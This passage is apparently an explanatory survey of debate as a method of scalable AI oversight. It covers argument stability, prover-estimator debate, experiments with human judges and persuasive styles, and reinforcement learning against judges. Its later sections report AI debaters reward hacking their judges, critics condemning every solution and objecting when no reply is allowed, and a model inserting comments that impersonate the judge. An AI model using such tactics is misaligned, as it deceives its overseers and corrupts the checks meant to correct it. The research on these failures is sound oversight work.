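Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument if it is short enough for a random search to find any flaw, or robust enough to be correct unless it has many flaws. This suggests a stricter standard of trusting an argument only if its conclusion survives small errors in its steps.

Researchers measure this property, called stability, with a number ρ (rho). Suppose each sub-claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong. The argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion then has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong, for every ε and however the errors are related. A lower ρ means a more stable argument.

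Suppose Alice lists nine signs that the fire started at the panel, and everyone has agreed that five would be enough to show it. All nine are in fact present. If each has at most a 10% chance of being wrong, the average number of wrong signs is at most 0.9. The conclusion fails only if at least five are wrong, which can happen at most 0.9 / 5, or 18%, of the time. The argument therefore has a ρ of 1.8. If the errors are independent, the chance of a wrong conclusion is only about 1 in 1,100.

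Now suppose Alice uses a chain of nine steps instead. The wiring was worn, the worn wiring overheated, the heat lit some dust, and so on until the whole warehouse was burning. The chain fails if any step is false. If each step has a 10% chance of being wrong and no two are wrong together, the chain fails 90% of the time, so its ρ is 9. Even if the errors are independent, it fails 61% of the time.

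### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, proposed a form of debate in which Bob doesn't have to find the false step. Alice is the prover, who makes the argument, and Bob is the estimator, who says how probable its parts are. A 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem. In the revised version, the debate goes as follows:

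1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether the fire started at the panel.
2. Bob states the probability that the answer is yes. Alice receives a small opening reward, which on average is proportional to the probability he gave her answer.
3. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then lists sub-claims that would settle the question under a rule agreed in advance.
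4. Bob states how probable each combination of true and false sub-claims is.
5. The protocol compares Bob's earlier probability with what his new ones imply. If they differ in the direction Alice predicted, she gains on average in proportion to the difference. If they differ in the other direction, she loses the same amount. If she said "about right", she gains and loses nothing.
6. Alice picks a sub-claim, and the debaters repeat steps 3 to 5 for it. In the last round, the judge decides the remaining claim, and Alice gains or loses according to how far Bob's probability was from the judge's answer and whether she predicted the direction.

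Bob's reward is always the opposite of Alice's, and the stakes are multiplied by ρ each round. In older forms of recursion, Bob had to choose a sub-claim to dispute. Here Alice has to show where Bob's probabilities are wrong, so he does well if neither of them can find the error.

In the example of the two arguments about the panel, suppose there is one round of sub-claims before the judge decides and ρ is 1.8. The opening reward is then at most 0.31, the stake in the first round is 0.56, and the stake in the last is 1.

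If the panel did start the fire and Bob says so with certainty, Alice receives 0.31. If he dishonestly says 30% instead, her opening reward falls to 0.09. But to stay consistent when she lists the nine signs, Bob must give a 70% chance that at least five are wrong. Even if he spreads his doubt evenly, he must give each sign a 39% chance of being wrong. Alice then picks any sign, the judge confirms it, and she gains 0.39, so Bob loses by doubting a true argument.

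If Alice uses the nine-step chain, Bob can defend his 30% by claiming a 70% chance that exactly one step is wrong. Each step then has only an 8% chance of being wrong. When the judge confirms a step, Alice gains just 0.08, which is less than Bob saved by reducing her opening reward.

Finally, suppose the panel did not start the fire, and Alice's chain contains one false step that neither debater can identify. Bob gives her conclusion no chance of being true and each step an 8 in 9 chance. If Alice picks a step at random and says his probability is too low, she gains 1/9 eight times out of nine and loses 8/9 the other time, so on average she gains nothing.

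| Alice's argument | Bob's probability for her conclusion | Alice's average reward |
|---|---|---|
| True, and needs five of nine signs | 100% | 0.31 |
| True, and needs five of nine signs | 30% | 0.48 |
| True, and needs all nine steps | 100% | 0.31 |
| True, and needs all nine steps | 30% | 0.17 |
| False, with one false step that nobody can find | 0% | 0 |

### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem gives each debater a different guarantee. Let *d* be the number of times Alice splits a claim into sub-claims. If she can answer every sub-claim correctly and her argument is ρ-stable, she can earn at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) on average by being honest, however much computing power Bob has. In the example, this is 1/1.8², or about 0.31.

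Bob's guarantee doesn't require stability. Whatever strategy Alice uses, Bob has one that limits her average reward to about 1/ρ^(*d*+1) times the fraction of questions she answers correctly. If she is right 70% of the time, she can expect at most about 70% of the reward she could get by being completely honest. An unstable argument may cause a true answer to lose, but it doesn't help a false answer win. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore say that the method needs stability to be useful but not to be safe.

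These guarantees apply to averages over many questions, so the judge may still reward a wrong answer to a particular one. The theorem shows that Bob has a good strategy but gives no practical way to find it, because the procedure in the proof requires the correct answers. Developers would have to hope that training finds such a strategy. Since Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest updating Bob several times for each update to Alice.

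Bob may also need a lot of computation. The theorem's upper limit on how much he needs grows more than eightfold with every sub-claim Alice adds to a step, because he has to consider every combination of answers. The researchers treat the number of sub-claims as small and fixed, but this growth is a drawback for arguments that rely on many pieces of evidence at once, which are the ones most likely to be stable. Bob might need far less than the upper limit, but the paper has no experiments that test this.

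### How much of the problem remains

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) presented the method to other AI safety researchers in *Prover-Estimator Debate*. Beth Barnes replied that it was an impressive piece of mathematics, but she did not think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Her concern had always been how to tell honest arguments from obfuscated ones. A judge who ignores every argument that might be obfuscated can avoid being fooled, but will also ignore many honest arguments.

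Jacob Pfau, another researcher, asked whether most people had understood the problem this way. If they had feared that obfuscated arguments would help false answers win, the theorem should reassure them. Barnes answered that the protocol still doesn't solve the examples she and Christiano gave in 2020. The table supports both of them, since Alice earns nothing with the false chain but also earns less than she should with the true one.

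Barnes saw two ways the remaining problem might prove manageable. Obfuscated arguments might be rare in practice, either because they are hard to make or because honest debaters can usually find a short, stable argument. She thought the honest debaters in her own experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. Alternatively, someone might design a protocol that shows whether the debaters could have found a flaw. Geoffrey Irving agreed that the question needed more experiments, and said those since 2020 had been too weak to detect the problem.

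Other readers questioned the theorem's assumptions. One asked what would happen if Alice knew where the flaw was and Bob didn't. Irving replied that the method assumes two debaters with similar knowledge and abilities, such as two copies of one model. If Alice is a stronger model, she may be able to make arguments that Bob can't defend against.

Charlie Steiner asked about judges with a consistent bias, such as a tendency to think unpleasant claims improbable. Alice could choose sub-claims on which the bias made the judge's answers inconsistent. Bob would then lose either for disagreeing with the judge or for contradicting himself. Irving accepted that this was a serious problem. Debate is a faster substitute for having people check every step, so it can't be relied on if people would reach the wrong answer even by checking every step.

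### Rejecting sensitive arguments

In October 2026, Li and colleagues proposed a simpler protocol that applies the standard of stability directly. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and says which are true. Bob calculates ρ for this step, and if it is above an agreed limit, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise, he picks a sub-claim at random, with a higher chance for those that matter more to the conclusion, and the debate continues on that one.

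Suppose the claim depends on whether most of 99 papers support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 papers must fail to support it, so Bob has about a 1 in 4 chance of picking one of them at random. If Alice says that only 50 papers support the claim, one wrongly counted paper is enough to make it false, and Bob's chance falls to 1 in 50.

If ρ is 4 and the debaters split claims three times, Bob has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false answer in a single debate. About 190 debates would give him a 95% chance of catching it at least once. If every claim had 99 sub-claims, checking everything would take 970,299 judgements.

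This guarantee holds for each question, not just on average, and Bob's strategy doesn't depend on Alice's. But an honest Alice still loses if she has only a sensitive argument. Li and colleagues defend this result because they think a judge should distrust any argument that depends on many fuzzy human judgements and would fail if one of them were wrong.

They also proved that no protocol can do much better if it uses the judge only to answer particular questions. The number of answers needed grows in proportion to ρ to the power *d*, so when every step in a chain matters, such a protocol takes about as much work as checking everything. This supports Barnes's view that the difficulty goes beyond any one protocol. The proof does not rule out a protocol that does better by using knowledge of how the judge reaches answers, but Li and colleagues think the known methods for doing this are unlikely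 to work for human judgement. They also ask whether a protocol could make better use of Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice.

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) reports a small experiment on a related condition. A system had to prove the result of a majority vote among classifiers that each saw only a few pixels of an image. The method made checking the largest votes less work, but the researchers had chosen 50 images for which the vote was robust. They also note that the checker could have estimated the result on its own by sampling some of the votes. The experiment shows that such a protocol can run, but gives no evidence about how often real arguments are robust.

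### Which arguments are stable

Arguments from many weak, independent reasons are the best candidates for stability. Brown-Cohen and Irving report that any argument has a stable version if there is enough independent evidence for each of its smallest claims. Their construction takes a majority vote among the pieces of evidence, a method the mathematician John von Neumann used to build reliable machines from unreliable parts.

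The protocol doesn't check that the evidence is independent. If all nine of Alice's signs came from one set of photographs, a mix-up over the photographs could make all nine wrong. The chance of a wrong conclusion could then be 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 1,100. Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open whether a human judge, given three pieces of evidence, could accurately tell whether they are independent.

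Mathematical proofs are usually unstable because each step must hold. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could write the mathematical parts of an argument in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and use debate for the rest. This would not help in a case Pfau described, where the debate is about whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another and the judge can't see the proof. The debaters might argue about which proof would be more natural, but it's unclear what independent evidence they could offer.

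Close cases can be unstable even when all the evidence is good, as when 50 of 99 papers support a claim. With even starting odds, the three original facts about the fire also make a close case. The panel is the more likely cause, but removing either the burns or the inspection would reverse the verdict. But ρ is only 2, because the judge needs to check just two facts. An error would be easy to find, so obfuscation isn't the difficulty here. Stability also doesn't help the judge decide whether the burns and the inspection outweigh the smell, because it assumes everyone already agrees how the facts combine.

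Arguments that an action is safe will often be unstable. If an AI system wants to delete 1,000 files, the deletion may be safe only if nobody needs any of them, which gives the argument a ρ of 1,000. Even if the system checked every file correctly, the judge has little reason to trust its conclusion without repeating most of the work. Backing up the files first would help here too, because the argument would then depend mainly on whether the backup works, which the judge can test before the system deletes anything.

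## How well human judges decide

Rules for deciding the winner, likelihood ratios and tests of stability all depend on a judge who can recognise good support when a debater points it out. To test how well people do this, researchers ask questions with known answers, use judges who lack the evidence or expertise to answer alone, and measure how often they are right. Results range from 84% correct to barely better than chance.

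### Early experiments

In OpenAI's 2019 physics debates, Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on a debate. They chose questions that smart, attentive people often get wrong and that no single argument would settle.

At first, the debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text, and the researchers planned to have paid online workers judge the transcripts. But they worried that these workers would rush, so they switched to more careful judges who could question the debaters. The debates still didn't work reliably, even when very smart and motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

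The main problem was that a dishonest debater could avoid giving a definite answer. In a debate about an iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand and asked an unrelated question in return. Judges lost track of which objections the debaters had answered, and the debaters often just repeated their best points. These failures led the researchers to adopt recursion, cross-examination and the assumption that one debater is honest. They also gave up statistical comparisons to revise the rules faster, so their work is better evidence of how free-text debate fails than of how much the later rules helped.

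In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues tested short debates on hard reading-comprehension questions. They tried one-turn debates and then two-turn debates, in which the debaters could respond to each other. According to Carro and colleagues, neither version made judges more accurate.

### Human debaters and a hidden story

Longer debates between skilled people gave better results. For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues recruited 19 people as both debaters and judges, including 12 members of New York University's debate team. The questions were about science fiction stories of roughly 28,000 characters. The debaters could read the whole story, but the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations that the software marked as genuine. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and decided whether to continue.

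The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single adviser who has a 50% chance of arguing for the wrong answer. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. A gap this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. The researchers estimated that the highest achievable accuracy was about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or faulty. Debates were shorter than consultancies. They revealed only 3.5% of the story on average, so the judges were not simply reading it for themselves.

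In consultancy, a single adviser argues to the judge without an opponent. Human advisers who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. In about half of the wrong consultancy verdicts, the judge had failed to get crucial evidence from a dishonest adviser. An opponent with access to the story could have quoted it. Showing that a speaker can mislead people when unopposed is therefore a reason to want an opponent, but it doesn't show that the same speaker would win a debate. It also doesn't show that an opponent would always find the missing evidence and explain it well enough.

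The benefit of an opponent depends on how well the adviser can deceive. When GPT-4 replaced the human speakers, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 argued so badly for wrong answers that judges were right more often when it was dishonest than when it was honest.

The researchers also classified the causes of wrong verdicts. A verdict could have more than one cause.

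| Cause of the wrong verdict | Debates | Consultancies |
|---|---|---|
| The honest speaker left out important evidence | 46% | 20% |
| The judge missed a clear argument from the honest speaker | 38% | 20% |
| The dishonest speaker appealed to a false intuition | 29% | 24% |
| The judge stopped after one round | 25% | 8% |
| The debaters didn't respond to each other | 21% | 0% |
| The judge misread the question | 17% | 4% |
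| The question or its official answer was faulty | 13% | 4% |
| Rhetoric and style swayed the judge | 8% | 8% |
| The judge couldn't get key evidence from a dishonest adviser | Not applicable | 52% |

Only about 25 debates ended in a wrong verdict, so 8% is two debates. Even so, most of the errors came from missing evidence or inattention, which a better way of weighing evidence would not have corrected. In a third of the wrong debate verdicts, the judge stopped after one round or immediately after switching sides, before anyone could answer the argument behind the decision. The researchers suggest requiring another round in such cases but didn't test this.

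The judges' instructions also differed from the original proposal. Michael and colleagues told judges to work out which answer the question's author had marked as correct. They did not ask judges to punish every lie as heavily as possible, because an honest debater might misread the story. Judges still usually ruled against anyone they caught in an obvious lie. In two of the wrong verdicts, the debater they caught was defending the right answer. This is the main danger of ruling against the first debater to say something false.

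A judge is calibrated if their stated confidence matches how often they are right. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 11 percentage points in debates, compared with 17 in consultancies. But when judges were at least 95% confident after a debate, they were right only 88% of the time. If a safety check required at least 95% confidence from similar judges, about one in eight of the verdicts that met the requirement would be wrong.

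Overconfidence also lowered the judges' scores. Each judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. Judges of human debates averaged −0.89. If they had reached the same verdicts but stated 84% confidence every time, they would have averaged about −0.77 or better. They lost more points through confident mistakes than they gained by varying their confidence between verdicts.

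Judges may improve with practice, since the judges in this study learned the right answer after every debate. The better half were right at least 90% of the time. However, the researchers did not compare trained judges with untrained ones, and some of the best judges may have been lucky. The researchers also added consultancy months after the debates began, when the mix of participants had changed, which weakens the comparison between debate and consultancy.

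### Judges with prior beliefs

Unlike the judges of the science fiction debates, people often already have an opinion about the answer. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people who accepted mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical of them to judge specific claims, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical ones. Each judge gave a first verdict, then read either a three-round debate between two copies of GPT-4o or the arguments of one copy defending a randomly chosen side. Judges could question the speakers, who cited sources.

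Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy, in which judges hear from a single adviser, lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. The two groups of judges gained about equally from debate but responded differently to consultancy.

| Judges' prior beliefs | Before and after debate | Before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% to 71.1% | 63.4% to 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% to 69.0% | 59.3% to 64.3% |

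Debate's advantage over consultancy is clear for the mainstream group but not for the sceptics. In the main text, the researchers treat the 4.7-point difference in the sceptics' final accuracy as possibly due to chance, but in a figure caption they call it statistically significant, meaning that chance would rarely produce it.

Having a second debater argue the other side mainly helped judges keep right answers. Of the judges who were right at first and then heard a lone adviser argue for the wrong answer, only 49% were still right at the end. Mainstream judges gave up a right answer in 23% of consultancies and 9% of debates. Debate had no clear advantage in correcting mistakes. Among judges who were confident but wrong, 33% changed their minds after a debate and 42% after a consultancy, a difference that could be due to chance.

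Rahman and colleagues measured calibration with the Brier score, the average squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome, where lower is better. The score was 0.231 for debate and 0.335 for consultancy, in which judges heard a single adviser. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, so judges in consultancy would have done better by favoring neither answer. After debates, judges could have improved their score to 0.21 by stating 70% confidence every time.

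Carro and colleagues used less familiar subjects in 2026, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. They had no private documents to quote, and each had three turns of at most 100 words. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy, although the fall could be due to chance. The debate group started ten points lower, so it had more mistakes to correct, which may exaggerate the advantage of debate.

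Judges in this study were right more often when they were highly confident. Across the single-judge debates and those followed by group discussion, judges were right about 61% of the time. Those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but they made up only 28% of the total. If judges less confident than this had to leave the debate undecided, nearly three quarters of debates would have no verdict, and a quarter of the remaining verdicts would still be wrong.

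### Changing the style of an argument

A debater can change how persuasive an argument is without changing its evidence. Researchers at Brown University tested how far this sways people and reported the experiment in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, October 2026). They used four short detective stories, about a missing quarterback, diamond necklace, briefcase and school trophy. One AI debater accused the culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers of the story had found most suspicious. Each debater presented some facts, made an argument and gave a rebuttal. Judges read the debate but not the story.

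In these debates, as in the warehouse case, a judge has to compare reasons that aren't conclusive. In the necklace story, for example, a colonel's coat has pockets large enough to hide the necklace, but the carpet has marks from another guest's pointed heels.

The researchers then rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal in one of four styles. In the warehouse case, Alice could use them as follows:

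- **Anchoring:** She keeps returning to the burns and asks whether each new fact is enough to outweigh them.
- **Verbosity:** She adds a second relevant reason, such as the failed inspection, and explains it at length.
- **Fallacy:** She relies on one of seven common errors in reasoning, for example that the inspection failure must have caused the fire because it came first.
- **Jargon:** She calls the burns "a thermal damage gradient" to sound more expert.

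With two versions of each style for each side, there were 64 altered debates in addition to the four originals. The researchers excluded 31 of the 400 participants, nearly all for reading too fast. Each of the other 369 judged one debate and earned a small bonus for identifying the culprit. The researchers told them to choose the side accusing the real culprit, but did not say how to weigh the evidence.

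Judges chose the first speaker 66.9% of the time when that speaker used the altered style, and 49.7% of the time when the second speaker used it. The average shift towards the speaker using the altered style was half this difference, or 8.6 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is 2.9 to 14.2 points, so the effect is probably real but could be small or fairly large.

| Style | Shift towards the altered side, in points | 95% interval |
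|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacy | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Verbosity | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |

No single style had a statistically significant effect, since only about 75 people judged each one. The researchers also found no evidence that the styles differed in strength. The experiment therefore does not establish that people overlook fallacies in particular, even though the estimate for fallacies is close to the overall average.

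The original debates make the average harder to interpret. Judges chose the first speaker in 70.8% of them, slightly more often than when that speaker's style was altered, so all of the apparent shift came from debates in which the second speaker's style was altered. But only 72 people judged the originals, so the 70.8% could easily be off by ten points. Comparing the two altered conditions with each other gives firmer evidence that style matters than comparing either one with the originals.

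### The effect on right and wrong verdicts

The altered style helped the right side as often as the wrong side, so overall accuracy barely changed, from 51% in the original debates to 52% in the altered ones. But the published counts imply that judges were right about 60% of the time when the culprit's accuser used the altered style, and about 43% when the innocent suspect's accuser did. If only dishonest debaters used these styles, accuracy could fall substantially. The researchers never altered both sides in the same debate, so it is unclear whether the effects would cancel out if both debaters used the altered style.

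The 51% accuracy in the original debates is worrying even though nobody had altered them. The researchers had made the task hard by choosing an innocent suspect who looked guilty. They also didn't ask judges for a verdict before the debate, so the results don't show whether debate helped a little, did nothing or made judges less accurate.

How the researchers selected the altered debates probably affected the size of the shift. Six AI models judged each debate, and the researchers kept it only if at least one model moved towards the altered side and none moved away. They rewrote any debate that failed this test until it passed. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of alterations that had already worked on a model, and ordinary jargon might have less effect. Training could select for similar alterations, though, since it reinforces whatever persuades the judge.

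The opponent also couldn't respond to the change in style, because Liu and colleagues left the other side's speeches unchanged. Nobody pointed out a fallacy or put the jargon into plain words, which debate relies on opponents to do. The experiment shows that judges often fail to discount a persuasive style on their own, but they might discount it once an opponent has explained how it works.

In the verbosity condition, a shift may have been reasonable because the altered side gave an additional relevant reason. A judge who combines likelihood ratios should usually become somewhat more confident after hearing one. The other three styles are a better test of how judges respond to presentation alone.

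Speaking order seemed to matter more than style, but four stories are too few to separate its effect from the difficulty of the case. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. However, the same side spoke first in every version of a story. The side accusing the culprit opened in the quarterback and necklace stories, which may have been easier than the other two.

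Because each participant judged only one debate, the study also cannot show whether people would learn to resist these styles. Someone who judged many debates, and found out the right answer after each one, might become more suspicious of jargon or learn which kinds of evidence to trust.

### What the judges noticed

After giving their verdicts, participants said whether they had noticed any bias in how the debaters argued. For the altered debates 55% said yes, compared with 49% for the originals. Only 30% of those who read an altered debate correctly named the altered side, and 11% also recognised the style.

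Of the people who named the altered side, 48% had voted for it, compared with 63% of everyone else. Noticing the style might have helped them resist it. But they named the side after voting, so some may have called it biased because they already disagreed with it.

Noticing the style did not make judges more accurate either. Judges who identified the altered side were right 52% of the time, and the others 51%. Spotting a fallacy weakens an argument without showing that its conclusion is false, and in this experiment the altered side was right about half the time. A judge who votes against Alice because she uses jargon is still judging the cause of the fire by her style.

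Fewer than half of the 107 judges who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right. In the study by Carro and colleagues, however, judges' confidence was a useful guide to how often they were right, so developers would have to check whether confidence is informative for each kind of question before relying on it. Experience of judging debates did not improve accuracy, and people who knew detective stories well were right less often than those who didn't (42% compared with 58%).

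The researchers also analysed 242 written explanations. Judges who relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the other judges. Those who relied on suspects' opportunity to commit the crime were right 41% of the time, and those who relied on suspicious behaviour were right 29% of the time.

The value of physical evidence depended on the story. In the necklace case, 29 of the 34 judges who relied on it were right, compared with 4 of the other 16. In the quarterback case, judges who relied on it did slightly worse, with 63% right compared with 76% of the others. In the two hardest stories, hardly any explanations relied on physical evidence. In the warehouse case, telling judges to concentrate on physical evidence would favour Alice, who has burn marks, over Bob, who has a worker's report of a smell, even if the heater had started the fire.

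Relying on physical evidence didn't protect judges from the altered styles either. Of the 45 judges who did so in altered debates, 31 chose the altered side. Only two of the eight judges who looked for inconsistencies chose the altered side, but eight people are too few to support a general rule.

### Testing the standard itself

None of these experiments gave different standards to people judging the same debates, so we cannot learn from them whether critical questions, likelihood ratios or a stricter threshold lead to better verdicts. Comparing the studies with each other does not settle this either, because their questions, debaters and judges differed as well as their instructions.

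Some studies included a procedure that might help judges but did not vary it. Rahman and colleagues required a written justification for every final verdict, after both debates and consultancies, so their results can't show whether having to give reasons improves judgement. Liu and colleagues suggest that judges use a checklist covering the evidence, the logic and the replies to objections before they decide. They cite work on courtroom judges and say that such aids have made decisions more consistent. More consistent decisions aren't necessarily more accurate, though, because judges who all prefer long speeches can agree with one another and still be wrong.

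Carro and colleagues came closest to testing the standard in their work on juries, which varied how several people's judgements were combined into one verdict. Under majority voting, groups were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. When more confident people's votes counted for more, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it.

Most of this improvement came from the debate, not the voting. The researchers calculated the votes afterwards from individual verdicts, which were already right about 61% of the time. Majority voting therefore added only one or two percentage points, and weighting the votes by confidence added about four. Small juries offer a limited gain even under ideal conditions. If three judges are each right 61% of the time and err independently, the majority is right 66% of the time. The gain is smaller if they share a mistaken intuition.

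Discussing the debate did not measurably improve people's accuracy. In one condition, two to four people talked for up to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator after reading the debate. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. When people discussed the debate with two AI models, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be chance. Neither condition told people what to discuss, so a jury that had to work through a list of critical questions might do better.

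In a fairly simple direct test, researchers could randomly assign people to judge the same debates under different standards, such as voting for the side that seems right, answering critical questions first, or writing down how strongly each fact favours each side. Suppose the simple vote gave 55% accuracy and another standard gave 65%. If each person judged one debate, the researchers would need about 375 judges per standard, slightly more than the detective study's whole sample, to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

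The debaters would also have to know which standard the judge was using. If Alice knows the judge will ask six questions about her expert, she can prepare convincing answers to all six, even if the expert is unreliable. A standard that helps people judge ordinary debates might work less well against debaters who have practised satisfying it.

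## What happens when debaters are trained to satisfy a judge

A standard can work well on arguments that people wrote without knowing about it, then fail once developers train debaters to satisfy a judge who uses it. Training reinforces whatever wins, including tactics that the standard's author never meant to reward. Suppose a judge accepts an expert's opinion only if the expert has examined the evidence. At first, this rule helps the judge discount the opinion of Rivera, a fire investigator who saw only a few photographs. But after thousands of debates, a debater may learn to write "after a full examination" whenever it cites an expert, because arguments with that phrase tend to win. The rule then no longer helps the judge tell which experts examined the evidence.

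AI researchers call this reward hacking, or earning a high reward by exploiting faults in the scoring instead of doing the task well. In a debate, the opponent can reply that Rivera never opened the panel. So the success of training depends on whether opponents learn to expose such tactics as quickly as debaters learn to use them.

### Random and systematic errors

Suppose a judge picks the wrong side in 20% of debates, at random. Honest arguments still win 80% of the time, so training still favours them, although it takes longer. A debater can't learn to repeat the dishonest wins, because the arguments that won by luck have nothing in common. Developers can also ask the judge several times and average the answers, as Kenton and colleagues did with eight votes. Random errors are usually less serious than consistent ones, though the worst cases that Lechner and colleagues constructed show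 that a learner can't always recover from a judge's errors.

Systematic errors follow a pattern, and training can exploit the pattern. Suppose Bob is defending a false answer, and 2% of the arguments he might write contain an emphatic phrase that always convinces the judge. If he writes one argument, he has a 2% chance of using the phrase. If he writes *n* arguments and submits the one the judge likes best, his chance of fooling the judge is

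1 − 0.98ⁿ

which is 18% for ten arguments and 87% for a hundred. Asking the judge eight times doesn't help, because all eight votes contain the same mistake. Training can make the problem worse than selection does, since it also makes Bob more likely to write the phrase in the first place.

A test on ordinary arguments would have shown that this judge is fooled only 2% of the time. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes the same danger for research written by AI systems. If developers train a system on human approval, the errors left in its work will mostly be ones that reviewers miss.

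### Early experiments with persuasive debaters

If debate works as its designers hope, more persuasive debaters should make judges more accurate, because the debater with the right answer should benefit more from the extra skill. Akbir Khan and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Like Michael and colleagues, they used questions about stories that only the debaters could read. To make the debaters more persuasive without training them, they had each one write several versions of an argument and kept the version that a model rated most persuasive.

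After a debate, AI judges answered 76% of the questions correctly and human judges 88%. AI and human judges who saw neither the story nor a debate scored 48% and 60%, respectively. More persuasive debaters also led to more accurate verdicts. However, any reliable information about the story could have helped these judges a lot, and the debaters supplied it in quotations that software had checked.

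*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., Google DeepMind, 2024), which used only AI judges, found that stronger debaters made judges more accurate, but by less than in earlier work. Debate again helped when the judge could not see the text. On tasks where the judge had the same information as the debaters, such as mathematics, results were mixed compared with letting the judge answer alone.

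In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) went further and trained the debaters. They used a small open model, Llama 3 8B, on the same kind of reading question. Two copies of the model each wrote an opening speech without seeing the other's, and then a reply. The reward for each speech was the judge's expected final confidence in that debater's side, so training didn't require the correct answers.

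The judge became 4 percentage points more accurate after the debaters had trained, a statistically significant gain. The researchers also trained lone advisers for consultancy, but the judge did not become more accurate as the advisers became more persuasive. The judge was nearly as accurate when it read two advisers' separate cases side by side as when it judged a debate. Most of debate's advantage therefore came from hearing both sides, but accuracy rose with the models' skill only in debate.

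Arnesen and colleagues ran their experiment with a judge whose most obvious systematic error they had already reduced. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, originally agreed with a lone adviser 72% of the time, although the adviser was right only half the time. The researchers retrained the judge on verdicts by human judges until its confidence was better calibrated.

### Training against weaker judges in 2026

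More recent experiments let the model choose its own answer. In *RL on Debate Games shows Proposal Accuracy uplift alongside Judge Hacking* (July 2026), Wells and colleagues trained a model on the harder problems from a set of competition mathematics questions. One copy of the model proposed a solution, another criticised it, and a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, decided whether to accept the solution.

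The proposer's accuracy rose during training, more than when the researchers trained it against the same judge without a critic, but less than when they rewarded it for matching the known answers. The judge got worse over the same period. In the longer of the two debate formats, its agreement with the truth fell sharply after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it began to reject correct solutions.

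The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. In the longer format, it often first said that the solution appeared correct, then declared it wrong in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer answer. When the researchers tried a much stronger judge, which was nearly perfect at the start of training, the critic learned the same behaviour more slowly.

The proposer improved while the judge got worse, which is possible as long as the judge still accepts correct solutions more often than wrong ones. Suppose the critic persuades the judge to reject 90% of correct solutions and 98% of wrong ones. A correct solution then wins 10% of the time and a wrong one 2%, so being correct still makes a win five times as likely. The training method also compares each attempt with other attempts at the same problem, so a judge that is equally harsh on all of them does the proposer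 little harm. But if the critic persuaded the judge to reject everything, the proposer would no longer get a signal favoring correct solutions.

Developers who only want a better proposer can discard the critic and the judge after training. But if the verdict serves as a safety check, a judge who rejects nine out of ten correct solutions would also block most safe actions. Wells and colleagues were also cautious about the gain in accuracy. Their plotted results came from a single training run of each kind, and they had put more effort into the instructions for debate than into those for the comparison without a critic.

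Kenton and colleagues obtained a more encouraging result a month later, with more capable models and harder mathematics problems. Without a critic, the model learned to manipulate the judge by inserting comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500, and the model's accuracy eventually fell while its reward kept rising.

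With a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one, and 77.3% when the researchers used the correct answers as the reward. Debate therefore closed 45% of the gap. The researchers considered it more important that accuracy stayed near its peak with a critic. On a task with no known answers, developers could not see accuracy begin to fall, so they would not know when to stop training.

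Training did not make the critic honest. Kenton and colleagues told it in some runs to confirm correct solutions and criticise only serious flaws, and in others to make the strongest case against every solution. After training, it behaved the same way in both, rarely conceding and often complaining about ambiguous wording in the problem. The reward had overridden the instructions. A standard that only tells debaters to argue fairly is likely to fail in the same way, unless the judge can recognise unfair arguments and withhold the reward.

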